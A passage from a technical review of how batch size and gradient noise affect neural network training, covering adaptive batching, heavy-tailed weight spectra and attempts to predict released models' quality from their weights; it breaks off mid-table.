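The results for the largest models are less certain. At 1.3 billion weights, Marek and colleagues did not have the compute to tune their large-batch baseline and took its settings from GPT-3, but they tried four learning rates each for SGD and Adafactor. Srećković and colleagues kept $\beta_2$ at 0.95 throughout. If Marek and colleagues are right about $\beta_2$, that value put Adam at a disadvantage in the runs where SGD did better.

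These findings are consistent with those of Vyas and colleagues, who compared runs after equal numbers of steps. Marek and colleagues compared them after equal numbers of tokens, so a run with a batch size of 1 takes 512 times as many steps as a run with a batch size of 512. The theory of critical batch size predicts both outcomes, because larger batches make more progress per step and smaller ones make at least as much per token. Since every token is new, the validation loss measures how well optimization has worked, and the small-batch results can be explained without a generalization benefit.

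SGD benefits most from more training steps. Srećković and colleagues found that, with a fixed number of tokens, SGD became steadily worse as batches grew, while Adam improved up to some critical size. SGD caught up considerably when they allowed more steps at a given batch size, so its large-batch runs were slow rather than stuck at a bad solution.

A simplified optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient shows why Adam gains more from large batches. Let one weight have mean gradient $G$ and per-example standard deviation $\sigma$, with Gaussian noise. The average direction of the signed step is

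$$-\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{B}{2}}\,\frac{G}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\operatorname{erf}$ is a function that rises from 0 to 1 for positive inputs. If $G$ is a tenth of $\sigma$, a single example gives the correct sign only 54% of the time, and the average signed step is 8% of full length. A batch of 100 gives the correct sign 84% of the time and an average step of 68%. The average step of SGD is $-\varepsilon G$ at any batch size. Noise therefore slows the average progress of sign-based methods directly, while in SGD it only adds scatter. Adam isn't identical to this optimizer, but the two behaved similarly in the group's quadratic test problems.

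*The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) reports that making the batch 16 times larger partway through language-model pretraining led to a higher loss than continuing with small batches. Keeping small-batch updates in only the sharpest 0.001% of directions removed up to 59.5% of the difference over the next 8% of training, while keeping them in the same number of random directions barely helped. Much of the small-batch advantage therefore came from how training handled the sharpest directions, which is again a matter of optimization. The best optimizer also changed with the batch size, even after extensive tuning.

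### Adaptive batches and growing variance

In October 2026, Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?*, proposed another reason to enlarge batches during training. Standard theory assumes that gradient variance has a fixed upper limit everywhere. This fails even in linear regression, where the differences between examples' gradients can grow in proportion to the weights. Fazla and colleagues let the limit grow with the distance $d$ between the current weights and the initial ones:

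$$\text{gradient variance}\le q+p\,d^{\,a}.$$

An exponent $a$ of 0 gives the standard assumption, and $a=2$ gives the quadratic growth that some earlier theories allowed. In OLMo models with 100 million, 600 million and 1 billion weights, the fitted exponents were 0.98, 1.38 and 1.49. For the largest model, the fitted variance doubles at a distance of about 530 from the starting point.

The exponent $a$ affects how many examples training needs in the worst case. To reach a point where the gradient has length $\delta$, the best possible method needs a number of examples that grows as $\delta^{-(4+a)}$. Halving the target length takes 16 times as many examples if $a=0$ and about 45 times as many if $a=1.49$. Fazla and colleagues proved that, for $a$ up to 2, SGD achieves this rate if the batch size grows in step with the variance limit.

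They then trained the three models on 2, 12 and 20 billion tokens of C4. Their schedule starts with the small batch size and increases it to larger power-of-two multiples as the weights move further from their initial values. The table shows the validation loss, averaged over three random seeds.

| Weights | Small batch | Large batch | Adaptive batch | Steps, adaptive as share of small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
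| 100 million | 3.461 | 3.514 | 3.435 | 8.8% |
| 600 million | 2.919 | 2.871 | 2.848 | 8.1% |
| 1 billion | 2.685 | 2.670 | 2.633 | 5.3% |

The adaptive schedule had the lowest loss at every size. It also had the highest average accuracy on two tests of common-sense reasoning, where the 1-billion-weight model scored 51.9% and 36.5% with it, compared with 50.9% and 33.7% with small-batch training. This differs from Merrill and colleagues' experiment, in which the small batch had better task results.

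The results support adaptive batching more than they support the explanation. Fazla and colleagues measured the variance by moving untrained weights in random directions, so the fitted curves may not describe the path training takes. Merrill and colleagues also found that batch-size warmup worked without assuming anything about distance. In the comparison, tuning the learning rate only for the small batch favored it, but keeping $\beta_2$ at 0.95 for all batch sizes could have put it at a disadvantage under Marek and colleagues' rule.

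The same schedule had a different effect on image classifiers trained for many epochs. Fazla and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100. On both, small batches had the highest training loss but the lowest test loss, and the adaptive schedule's test loss was between those of small and large batches. On CIFAR-10, training loss was 0.00026 with small batches and 0.00020 with the adaptive schedule, so both networks had fitted the training data almost completely.

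On ImageNet, 90 epochs were not enough to produce this reversal. The large batch had the lowest test loss, 0.914, while the small and adaptive batches both had about 0.926. The reversal therefore probably depends on whether training repeats the data often enough for the network to fit them almost perfectly, rather than on the type of data (text or images) or on repetition alone.

### Repeated text and fine-tuning

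Language models can also show the small-batch advantage when their training text is limited. Vyas and colleagues trained GPT-2-small with repeated passes over a random subset of C4 containing about 100 million tokens. At first, the test losses followed those of their one-pass runs, with larger batches ahead at equal numbers of steps. Later the large-batch runs leveled off, and the small-batch runs reached a lower test loss. Because both experiments used the same architecture, optimizer, kind of text and other settings, the reversal is good evidence that repetition makes noise useful, although only for one small model.

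Fine-tuning often repeats a small data set for several epochs, so gradient noise could matter there. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion weights for five epochs on mathematics problems. When they trained all the weights, Adam worked as well with single examples as with batches of 16, and the smaller batch let them save memory by replacing Adam with Adafactor. The experiment was about memory and didn't compare models at equal training loss, so it can't show whether the noise reduced overfitting or the additional steps improved the fit.

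## Heavy-tailed weight spectra and their link to gradient noise

Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, examined only a network's weights, whereas measuring gradient variance also requires data and a loss function. They found heavy-tailed weight spectra in large, well-trained networks and proposed that training produces them as a form of implicit regularization they call heavy-tailed self-regularization. Their theory contains no term for gradient variance. Its link to gradient noise comes from an experiment in which smaller batches gave heavier tails, and from a mathematical argument about noise that multiplies the weights. Later experiments produced heavy tails without any batch noise, so a heavy tail isn't a reliable sign of noisy training.

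### The spectrum of a random matrix

A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$, which stretches some input directions and shrinks others. The eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ are the squares of these stretching factors. They depend on how the weights are arranged as well as on their sizes. Every entry of these two matrices has size 1:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}\ \text{has eigenvalues 2 and 2},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\ \text{has eigenvalues 4 and 0}.$$

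The rows of the matrix on the right are identical, so it stretches vectors in only one direction. Large eigenvalues are therefore a sign of correlated weights.

Before training, the weights are independent random numbers, and the Marchenko-Pastur law gives the shape of the spectrum. Suppose the matrix has at least as many rows as columns. Write $Q$ for the number of rows divided by the number of columns and $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the entries, and divide $W^\top W$ by the number of rows. In a large matrix, nearly all eigenvalues then lie between

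$$\sigma^2\left(1-\frac{1}{\sqrt Q}\right)^2\quad\text{and}\quad\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt Q}\right)^2.$$

If a layer's weight matrix $W$ has $N$ rows and independent random entries with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the eigenvalues of $W^\top W/N$ form a smooth hump with sharp edges, called the bulk. For a layer with 4,096 rows, 384 columns and $\sigma^2=1$, the bulk runs from 0.48 to 1.71.

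Training adds learned patterns to this random matrix. In the simplest pattern, every row is a multiple of the same row. Let $s$ be the sum of the pattern's squared entries divided by the number of rows, again with $\sigma^2=1$. If $s$ is greater than $1/\sqrt Q$, one eigenvalue leaves the bulk and moves to

$$\left(\frac1Q+s\right)\left(1+\frac1s\right).$$

In the same layer, the threshold is 0.31, about 0.08% of the layer's total squared weight. A pattern with $s=1$ puts an eigenvalue at 2.19, clearly outside the bulk, while a pattern below the threshold leaves no visible outlier. A layer with a Marchenko-Pastur spectrum may therefore still have learned something, as Martin and Mahoney emphasize.

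### Power-law tails and how alpha is fitted

In larger networks, Martin and Mahoney often found that the density of eigenvalues $\lambda$ fell off slowly, roughly in proportion to $\lambda^{-\alpha}$, rather than ending at a sharp edge. Here $\alpha$ is the tail exponent. Under such a power law, 10% of tail eigenvalues are more than ten times as large as the start of the tail if $\alpha=2$, 1% if $\alpha=3$ and 0.1% if $\alpha=4$.

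They estimated $\alpha$ with a standard method by Clauset, Shalizi and Newman. For a given starting point $\lambda_{\min}$ with $n$ eigenvalues above it, the estimate is

$$\alpha = 1+\frac{n}{\sum_i \ln(\lambda_i/\lambda_{\min})}.$$

If the tail starts at 1 and contains the eigenvalues 1.2, 1.5, 2 and 5, their logarithms add up to 2.89, and $\alpha$ is $1+4/2.89$, or about 2.4. The method tries many starting points and keeps the one whose power law is closest to the data. Multiplying all of a layer's weights by the same number leaves $\alpha$ unchanged, because the formula uses only ratios of eigenvalues.

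To check the estimates, Martin and Mahoney generated random matrices with independent heavy-tailed entries. If the density of the entries falls as $x^{-(1+\mu)}$, the density of their squares falls as $\lambda^{-(1+\mu/2)}$, and for $\mu$ below 4 the spectrum of a very large matrix has the same exponent as the squares. The fits were accurate for $\mu$ below 2, deviated substantially between 2 and 4, and were unreliable above 4. They therefore trust the method only for $\alpha$ between about 1.5 and 3.5.

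The three fully connected layers of AlexNet had power-law exponents of 2.29, 2.25 and 3.02. *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models* (Martin and Mahoney, 2019) reports that nearly all its fits to large image classifiers were in the reliable range. A power law, or one cut off at large values, fitted better than the alternatives tested, including a log-normal distribution. However, a log-normal tail can look just like a power law in real data.

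The heavy-tailed random entries are only a model of correlated weights. The individual weights of trained networks generally don't have heavy-tailed distributions. When Martin and Mahoney shuffled the entries of a trained layer, the spectrum returned to the Marchenko-Pastur shape. Shuffling changes only the arrangement of the entries, so the outlying eigenvalues must have come from correlations between the weights.

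### The 5+1 phases

Martin and Mahoney sort weight spectra into five phases, plus a sixth in which the layer degenerates. They interpret each step from random-like towards heavy-tailed spectra as stronger implicit regularization.

| Phase | Weight spectrum | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Random-like | Marchenko-Pastur bulk only | Learned patterns are too weak to show |
| Bleeding-out | A few eigenvalues at or just beyond the edge of the bulk | Patterns start to emerge |
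| Bulk+spikes | One or more eigenvalues far beyond the edge | A few strong patterns stand apart from the random part |
| Bulk-decay | The edge blurs into a tail | Correlations start to erode the bulk |
| Heavy-tailed | No good Marchenko-Pastur fit; roughly a power law | Correlations of every strength, with no boundary between signal and noise |
| Rank collapse | Many eigenvalues at zero and a few very large ones | Excessive regularization |

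Networks can go through several phases during training, and they don't all end in the same one. When Martin and Mahoney retrained the small LeNet-5 on MNIST, it ended in the bulk+spikes phase. In the spectrum of its first fully connected layer, the bulk reached about 3.5 and the spikes ranged from 5 to about 25. The network classified 99.25% of the test images correctly, so a network can generalize very well on an easy task without a heavy-tailed spectrum.

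The boundaries between phases are partly a matter of judgement. For one layer of a small network, Martin and Mahoney could fit a bulk with either 9 or 18 spikes, depending on where they drew the bulk's edge. They considered the best way to automate this choice an open problem.

### Changing the batch size in MiniAlexNet

To test whether the training procedure controls the phase, Martin and Mahoney trained MiniAlexNet, a reduced AlexNet with two convolutional and three fully connected layers, on CIFAR-10. They used SGD with momentum 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.01, and varied the batch size from 500 down to 2. Training ran for at most 100 epochs and stopped earlier if the loss met a set criterion. They pooled ten runs at each batch size to obtain smooth spectra.

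The spectrum of the first fully connected layer, which has the same dimensions as the earlier example, was random-like at batch sizes of 250 and above, bleeding-out at 100, and bulk+spikes at 32. At still smaller batch sizes, the spikes spread out and the bulk began to decay, and at a batch size of 2 the spectrum was consistent with a heavy tail. The second fully connected layer passed through four of the five phases.

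Martin and Mahoney report that test accuracy rose as the batch shrank, though they plot the accuracies without listing the values. The smallest batches may be an exception, because the paper describes test accuracy as first increasing with batch size and then gradually decreasing. Accuracy therefore seems to have peaked slightly above a batch size of 2, although the tail was heaviest at 2. Training accuracy was roughly flat up to a batch size of about 100 and fell beyond that.

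Their explanation for the result is that averaging over many examples hides fine correlations in the data, while small batches let the network learn these correlations and so produce more strongly correlated weights.

The experiment can't separate this explanation from the effect of the number of steps. An epoch has 100 steps at a batch size of 500 and 25,000 at a batch size of 2. With a constant learning rate $\varepsilon$, the learning rates summed over an epoch equal $\varepsilon N/B$, which is also the formula for injected noise. Both rise 250-fold as the batch size falls from 500 to 2, so the small-batch networks could move much further from their initial weights as well as receiving more noise. The fall in training accuracy suggests that the largest batches left the networks undertrained. An undertrained network would have an almost random spectrum and poor test accuracy even if noise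 had no benefit of its own.

Explicit regularization also changed the spectra. At a constant batch size, adding dropout moved the spikes to much larger values, and penalizing the size of the weights had a similar effect. Extreme weight penalties caused rank collapse. Unlike dropout, the weight penalty is not a source of noise, so the spectrum can change without a change in noise.

### The experiment repeated in 2025

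Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, repeated the experiment with a similar network, again on CIFAR-10 and with three runs per batch size. They stopped training when the loss fell below 0.01 or after 200 epochs. They report that all the networks reached that loss, which addresses the main weakness of the 2018 experiment.

However, they set the learning rate to 2 divided by the batch size, so the learning rate and batch size changed together. This is the opposite of the usual rule, which raises the learning rate with the batch size to keep the noise constant. The ratio of learning rate to batch size is therefore proportional to the inverse square of the batch size. In the table, a smaller value of the fitted parameter $\kappa$ means a heavier tail.

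| Batch size | Learning rate | Learning rate / batch size, relative to the first row | $\kappa$ | Spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 1 | Infinite | Random-like |
| 800 | 0.0025 | 1.6 | Infinite | Bleeding-out |
| 250 | 0.008 | 16 | Infinite | Bulk+spikes |
| 100 | 0.02 | 100 | 5.5 | Bulk-decay |
| 50 | 0.04 | 400 | 1.9 | Heavy-tailed |
| 5 | 0.4 | 40,000 | 0.001 | Rank collapse |

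The results confirm that the spectra pass through the phases in the expected order, even when the networks fit their training data about equally well. They don't separate the effect of batch size from that of learning rate. At a batch size of 5, many eigenvalues were zero, and Hodgkinson and colleagues concluded that excessive regularization impaired learning. More noise and a heavier tail therefore help only up to a point.

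The network trained with a batch size of 1,000 had a random-like spectrum even though it had fitted its training data, possibly because the experimenters initialized it with a scaling that favors the "lazy" regime, in which the weights hardly change. Sclocchi and colleagues found that more noise can take a network out of this regime, so the move from a random-like spectrum to spikes may partly reflect the network leaving the lazy regime.

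### The High-Temperature Marchenko-Pastur model

The parameter $\kappa$ comes from a model of how eigenvalues repel each other. Take a symmetric matrix with diagonal entries $a$ and $d$ and off-diagonal entry $b$. The distance between its two eigenvalues is

$$\sqrt{(a-d)^2+4b^2}.$$

The eigenvalues are equal only if $a=d$ and $b=0$, which rarely happens in a random matrix, so they tend to be spaced apart. If the matrix must be diagonal, $b$ is always zero, the eigenvalues are two independent numbers, and this repulsion disappears.

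Hodgkinson and colleagues write the joint density of $n$ eigenvalues as

$$\prod_i e^{-V(\lambda_i)}\prod_{i<j}|\lambda_i-\lambda_j|^{\kappa/n},$$

where $V$ determines which individual values are likely. The second product approaches zero when two eigenvalues come close, and $\kappa$ sets how strongly this discourages them from doing so. For a large matrix, the model gives the Marchenko-Pastur shape if $\kappa$ grows without limit. If $\kappa$ stays finite, it gives the High-Temperature Marchenko-Pastur distribution, which has a heavier tail the smaller $\kappa$ is. The tail of a weight spectrum in this model follows a power law that is cut off exponentially at very large eigenvalues.

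Matrices with more structure have less eigenvalue repulsion. The group calculates that the best-fitting $\kappa$ is zero for a diagonal matrix and equals the matrix size for a symmetric matrix with no other restrictions. A heavy tail would then mean that training has restricted the directions of the eigenvectors. This agrees with the observation that trained networks have heavy-tailed spectra but not heavy-tailed individual weights, which independent heavy-tailed entries can't explain.

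Correlations in the data can also make spectra heavy-tailed. Hodgkinson and colleagues argue that these correlations can't be the only cause, because different architectures trained on the same data would then have the same tail exponent, and their exponents differ.

The model also has "temperatures", which set how strongly it keeps the trained network close to the distribution of networks before training. These are easy to confuse with SGD noise. A lower temperature represents further training and makes the tail heavier. Neither the batch size nor the gradient covariance appears in the model. The link to batch size comes from fitting $\kappa$ after training, and the group considers it premature to connect $\kappa$ precisely with generalization.

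### How multiplicative noise produces power laws

A more direct link to gradient noise comes from Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2020), in *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization*. Take a model with one weight $w$, an input $x$, a label $y$ and the loss $\tfrac12(y-wx)^2$. A step of SGD on one example changes the weight to

$$(1-\varepsilon x^2)\,w+\varepsilon xy.$$

Because the example is chosen at random, each step multiplies the current weight by a random factor $1-\varepsilon x^2$ and then adds a random amount $\varepsilon xy$. Many theories of SGD include only the additive randomness.

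Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, and $x^2$ is 5 for four examples in five and 30 for the fifth. The factor multiplying the weight is then 0.5 with probability 0.8 and −2 with probability 0.2. Most steps halve the weight, but the additive term keeps it from settling at zero. Growing to $2^k$ times its usual size takes $k$ more doublings than halvings, and the probability that this ever happens is $(0.2/0.8)^k=4^{-k}$. Each doubling in size is therefore four times less likely, so the probability that $|w|$ exceeds $t$ falls roughly as $t^{-2}$, which is a power law even though $x^2$ takes only two values.

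The exponent is the positive number $a$ for which the average of $|\text{factor}|^a$ equals 1. Here $0.8\times0.5^2+0.2\times2^2=1$, so $a=2$. This is also the stability limit from the earlier analysis of where noisy training can settle, since the expected squared distance from the minimum is multiplied by exactly 1. Changing the batch size or learning rate has a large effect on the tail:

| Learning rate | Batch size | Possible factors | Exponent of the tail |
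|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 (80%), −2 (20%) | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.5 (64%), −0.75 (32%), −2 (4%) | About 4.5 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.75 (80%), −0.5 (20%) | No power law |

Larger batches make factors with absolute value above 1 rarer and the tail lighter. At half the learning rate, no factor exceeds 1 in absolute value, so the weight stays bounded if the labels do. Hodgkinson and Mahoney proved that linear regression always has a heavy tail if the inputs can take any value, because some inputs are then large enough to make the weight grow. They extended the argument to nonlinear models and other optimizers, including Adam, under conditions on how strongly each step stretches or shrinks distances.

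The theory describes the long-run distribution of the weights if training continues indefinitely with the same settings, but engineers usually lower the learning rate towards the end. The theory also requires the additive noise to persist. If the model could fit every label exactly, the weight in this example would converge to the right value with no remaining spread.

### Tails in gradients, in weights over time and in spectra

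Researchers have looked for heavy tails in the gradients of different batches, in the weights over the course of training, and in the eigenvalues of one weight matrix at one moment. A heavy tail in one of these doesn't imply a heavy tail in the others.

Hodgkinson and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Simsekli and colleagues, who observed a power law in the gradient lengths of large networks during training. Whether gradient noise is heavy-tailed remains disputed. Xie, Tang and colleagues, in *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, note that theory and experiments had produced evidence on both sides, without formal statistical tests. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) provides some evidence for heavy tails, reporting them in the gradient noise of nanoGPT, a small language model, trained on C4. The average size of the noise rose in proportion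 to the size of the gradient, which resembles multiplicative noise more than noise of constant strength.

The main theory of heavy-tailed weights over time comes from Hodgkinson and Mahoney and from *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD* (2020), in which Gurbuzbalaban and colleagues analysed linear regression in detail. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) points out that these results do not imply heavy-tailed gradient noise. In the worked example, for instance, if the labels take only a few values, so does the gradient at any fixed weight, and the power law comes entirely from repeated multiplication. Gradients collected over the whole run would still have a heavy tail, because the gradient grows with the weight.

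Heavy-tailed weights over time also don't imply a heavy-tailed weight spectrum, or vice versa. If all entries of a large random matrix are multiplied by one shared factor that follows the one-weight process above, each entry has a heavy-tailed distribution over time. At each moment, however, the matrix is a rescaled random matrix, so its spectrum has the Marchenko-Pastur shape. Conversely, a matrix with a heavy-tailed spectrum can stay constant over time.

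Hodgkinson and colleagues (2025) see a gap in the noise explanation because the theory predicts heavy tails in the weights themselves, but trained networks have them in the eigenvalues. It is an open question whether a similar multiplication process could act on the eigenvalues. The researchers also note that the known process seems to occur mainly when training is chaotic.

### Heavy tails without batch noise

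Kothapalli, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Crafting Heavy-Tails in Weight Matrix Spectrum without Gradient Noise* that full-batch training can produce heavy-tailed spectra, so batch noise is not necessary for them. They trained a two-layer network with 1,000 input units and 1,500 hidden units on 2,000 random Gaussian examples. Each label was the output of a "teacher", a fixed function of the example's position along a single direction, plus a random error that stayed the same throughout training. They trained only the first layer, using all the examples at every step, and then fitted the second layer on separate data.

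One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 left the spectrum almost unchanged, while a rate of 2,000 produced a spike. Such a high rate is possible because the gradients in this network are very small compared with the weights. Adam rescales its gradients, so a rate of 0.1 was enough to produce a spike. After ten steps, both gradient descent at a rate of 2,000 and Adam at a rate of 0.5 produced a heavy-tailed spectrum.

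The spike comes from learning, when a sufficiently large first step adds a strong pattern along the teacher's direction and pushes one eigenvalue out of the random bulk. Over further steps, the spike and the bulk interact, and the spectrum spreads into a heavy tail. Kothapalli and colleagues attribute this to alignment between the main directions of each update and those of the existing weights. *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about spikes in a theoretical model of SGD. In that model, what the network learns from the teacher accumulates over the steps, while the other contributions shrink as the number of inputs grows.

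A change in the weight spectrum did not guarantee better performance on new data. One step of gradient descent at the learning rate that produced a spike in the spectrum lowered the test loss. One step of Adam at learning rates above 1 lowered the training loss considerably but raised the test loss.

*Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022) also found that Adam is more likely than SGD to produce heavy tails. In one experiment, a few large Adam steps followed by small SGD steps gave a heavy-tailed spectrum at the end of training. In another comparison, a network trained with SGD developed one spike in its spectrum and had a test error of 0.108, while one trained with gradient descent had a test error of 0.339, worse than always predicting the average label. Noise may have helped in that case, but it did not create a heavy tail.

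These networks are much simpler than practical ones, as Kothapalli, Pang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in the published version of *From Spikes to Heavy Tails*. The mathematical results are even narrower. *A Full Adam Theorem for Spectral Heavy-Tail Onset* (2026) proves that heavy tails emerge under full-batch Adam in an idealized Gaussian model, and explicitly does not claim that Adam must produce them in general. Still, a single example is enough to show that heavy tails do not require batch noise, and Kothapalli and colleagues provided one. Their example leaves open how much batch noise contributes to the heavy tails of large networks.

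### What a heavy tail reveals about gradient noise

When only the batch size changes, as in the MiniAlexNet experiments, a heavier tail goes with more injected noise. But a large learning rate, Adam, a weight penalty or longer training could produce the same tail with less noise. When networks have different training histories, $\alpha$ is therefore not enough to infer the injected noise unless the other settings are also known.

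The link to measured gradient variance is weaker, because that variance depends on the data as well as the weights. The same network can have low variance on training images it has memorized and much higher variance on new images, even though its weight spectrum is the same. Shrinking the weights before a normalization layer also raises their gradient variance but leaves $\alpha$ unchanged. This insensitivity to scale helps if $\alpha$ is used to predict the quality of released models, but it also means that $\alpha$ can't replace the variance.

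A better test of the connection would change the noise while keeping the learning rate and number of steps the same, for example by adding noise to large-batch training as Wen and colleagues did, and then compare $\alpha$ and gradient variance at equal training loss. Neither MiniAlexNet experiment did this. The evidence is even weaker for very large models, since the controlled changes of batch size were made in a small image classifier, while the heavy tails of large networks were found by inspecting models after training.

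## Predicting the quality of released models from their weights

People who download a released model usually get its weights but not its training data. Martin, Mahoney and co-authors have therefore tried to predict the quality of released models from the tail exponent $\alpha$ and related measures of the weights. These measures ranked several families of image classifiers well. But the sign of their correlation with quality can depend on which models one compares, and the best-known measure failed a 2026 retest on newer weights. The evidence on large language models comes from a few short series of models that also differ in size.

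### Norms, alpha and weighted alpha

In *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020) analysed hundreds of public image and language models without training any networks or using any data. They used their software, WeightWatcher, to compute several measures from the weights, and compared these with the accuracies the models' developers had published.

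Each measure is computed from the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of a layer's matrix $W^\top W$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest. The last column gives the values, using base-10 logarithms, for an invented layer with eigenvalues 10, 5 and 2 and a tail exponent of 3.

| Measure | Formula for one layer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Log Frobenius norm | $\log\sum_i\lambda_i$ | 1.23 |
| Log spectral norm | $\log\lambda_{\max}$ | 1.00 |
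| Weighted alpha | $\alpha\log\lambda_{\max}$ | 3.00 |
| Log alpha-norm | $\log\sum_i\lambda_i^{\alpha}$ | 3.05 |

A network's score is the average over its layers, and a lower score should mean a better model. The first two measures are norms, which measure the size of the weights. The sum in the Frobenius norm equals the sum of the squared weights in the layer. Norms are natural candidates because many theoretical bounds on the generalization gap multiply the norms of the layers, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum. The last two measures are nearly equal because raising the eigenvalues to the power $\alpha$ makes the largest one dominate the sum.

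The plain average of $\alpha$ over the layers ignores the size of the weights. Weighted alpha gives more influence to layers with large eigenvalues. A heavier tail lowers the score through a smaller $\alpha$, but usually also raises it through a larger $\lambda_{\max}$.

### Families of image classifiers

The table shows how well each measure predicted the published accuracies within four series of ImageNet classifiers. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight-line fit accounts for.

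| Series | Models | Log Frobenius norm | Log spectral norm | Weighted alpha | Log alpha-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 8 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

(The original table lists six VGG models, but the accompanying plot names eight, and the reported rank correlations fit eight.)

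Weighted alpha was best for both ResNet series, including the largest one, where it reached 0.89, compared with 0.74 for the spectral norm. The spectral norm did better than weighted alpha for VGG and DenseNet. Kendall's $\tau$ between weighted alpha and accuracy ranged from −0.89 to −1, so a lower weighted alpha nearly always went with higher accuracy.

Three of the series are so short that a measure could rank one perfectly by chance. The probability is 1 in 24 for four models and 1 in 120 for five. The models in a series also differ mainly in depth. According to Martin and colleagues, the deepest VGG, ResNet and DenseNet models were the most accurate and the shallowest the least accurate, so a measure could score well just by tracking depth. The 19 ResNet-1K models are a harder test because they vary in more ways.

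The broader analysis is less informative than its size suggests. It covers 108 of more than 400 models, from 17 architectures and five data sets, but Martin and colleagues included only architectures in which the measures correlated positively with test error, so it can't show how often the measures fail. The summary table also gives average values of about 3.9 for $R^2$ and $\tau$, neither of which can exceed 1, so its figures can't show which measure was best. In a few families, including ShuffleNet, the spectral norm was uncorrelated with accuracy or correlated in the wrong direction, while the measures based on $\alpha$ still correlated in the right direction.

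The exponents of individual layers differed greatly between architectures. In the 152-layer ResNet, $\alpha$ stayed near 2 until close to the output. In the VGG models it rose from about 2 to 5 through the convolutional layers, and in the DenseNets it varied erratically and reached about 8. Martin and colleagues suggest that a low, stable $\alpha$ helps information pass through a network, which they call correlation flow. They also advise caution when comparing very different architectures.

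### GPT, GPT-2 and scale collapse

The language models in the study included OpenAI's GPT and four sizes of its successor, GPT-2. GPT and GPT-2 small have the same number of layers and nearly the same architecture, but GPT-2 small was trained on a larger and better data set and writes much better text. A good measure should therefore give GPT-2 small a lower score than GPT.

| Model | Log spectral norm | Weighted alpha |
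|---|---|---|
| GPT | 1.72 | 7.01 |
| GPT-2 small | 2.54 | 9.62 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.58 | 9.74 |
| GPT-2 large | 1.99 | 7.67 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.92 | 7.17 |

Both measures rate GPT as the best of the five models. From GPT-2 medium upwards they decrease with size, as expected.

Many layers of GPT have unusually small spectral norms, a symptom that Martin and colleagues call scale collapse. This distorts weighted alpha because the logarithm of a small eigenvalue is close to zero. For example, a poorly trained layer with $\alpha=6$ and a largest eigenvalue of 2 scores 1.8, while a well-trained one with $\alpha=3.5$ and a largest eigenvalue of 50 scores 5.9. The poorly trained layer looks better only because its norm is smaller.

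Plain $\alpha$ ranked the two models correctly. Its average was lower in GPT-2 small than in GPT, and it never exceeded 6 in GPT-2 small but reached 12 in some layers of GPT. Martin and colleagues report that their fitting method works very well for exponents between 2 and 4 but is imprecise for larger ones, so a value of 12 shows only that the spectrum has no clear power-law tail. Such a value may be enough to identify a badly trained layer. But average $\alpha$ hardly differed among the better models, at 3.82 for GPT-2 medium, 3.97 for large and 3.81 for XL.

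Martin and colleagues describe a similar problem in a 20-layer ResNet that a compression method had altered. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell slightly, from 91.45% to 91.02%, but its spectral norms suggested an improvement. Average $\alpha$ correctly indicated that the original network was better, although two of the original's layers had an $\alpha$ well above 6.

These examples show that norms can fail on damaged or undertrained models. They are weaker evidence that $\alpha$ succeeds, because there are only two pairs of models, and the researchers already knew which model in each pair was better.

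### Simpson's paradox

Pooling groups of models can reverse a correlation that holds within every group, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. The following six networks are an invented example.

| Depth | $\alpha$ | Log spectral norm | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 3.0 | 2.2 | 86 |
| Shallow | 3.2 | 2.1 | 85 |
| Shallow | 3.4 | 2.0 | 84 |
| Deep | 4.0 | 1.7 | 92 |
| Deep | 4.2 | 1.6 | 91 |
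| Deep | 4.4 | 1.5 | 90 |

The six networks form 15 pairs. In the six pairs of equal depth, the network with the lower $\alpha$ is more accurate, so $\tau$ is −1 at each depth. In the other nine, the deep network has both the higher $\alpha$ and the higher accuracy. The pooled $\tau$ is $(9-6)/15=0.2$, so a higher $\alpha$ wrongly appears to be better. The $\tau$ for the spectral norm reverses the other way, from +1 at each depth to −0.2 overall.

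Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, found this pattern in real networks. Jiang and several colleagues had released these networks, about 150 small image classifiers, for a contest they ran in 2020 on predicting generalization. Task 1 contained VGG-like networks trained on CIFAR-10, and Task 2 contained Network-in-Network models trained on house-number photographs. The networks fall into ten groups. Those in the same group have the same depth but differ in batch size, dropout or weight decay, and some also differ in width.

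When Martin and Mahoney pooled the networks in Task 2, the more accurate ones had smaller spectral norms, as expected, but the trend reversed among networks of the same depth. For $\alpha$, the expected trend appeared at every depth but reversed in the pooled data. The table gives each measure's $\tau$ with test accuracy, which is expected to be negative, averaged over the groups in each task.

| Measure | Task 1, fixed depth | Task 2, fixed depth |
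|---|---|---|
| Log spectral norm | 0.61 | 0.36 |
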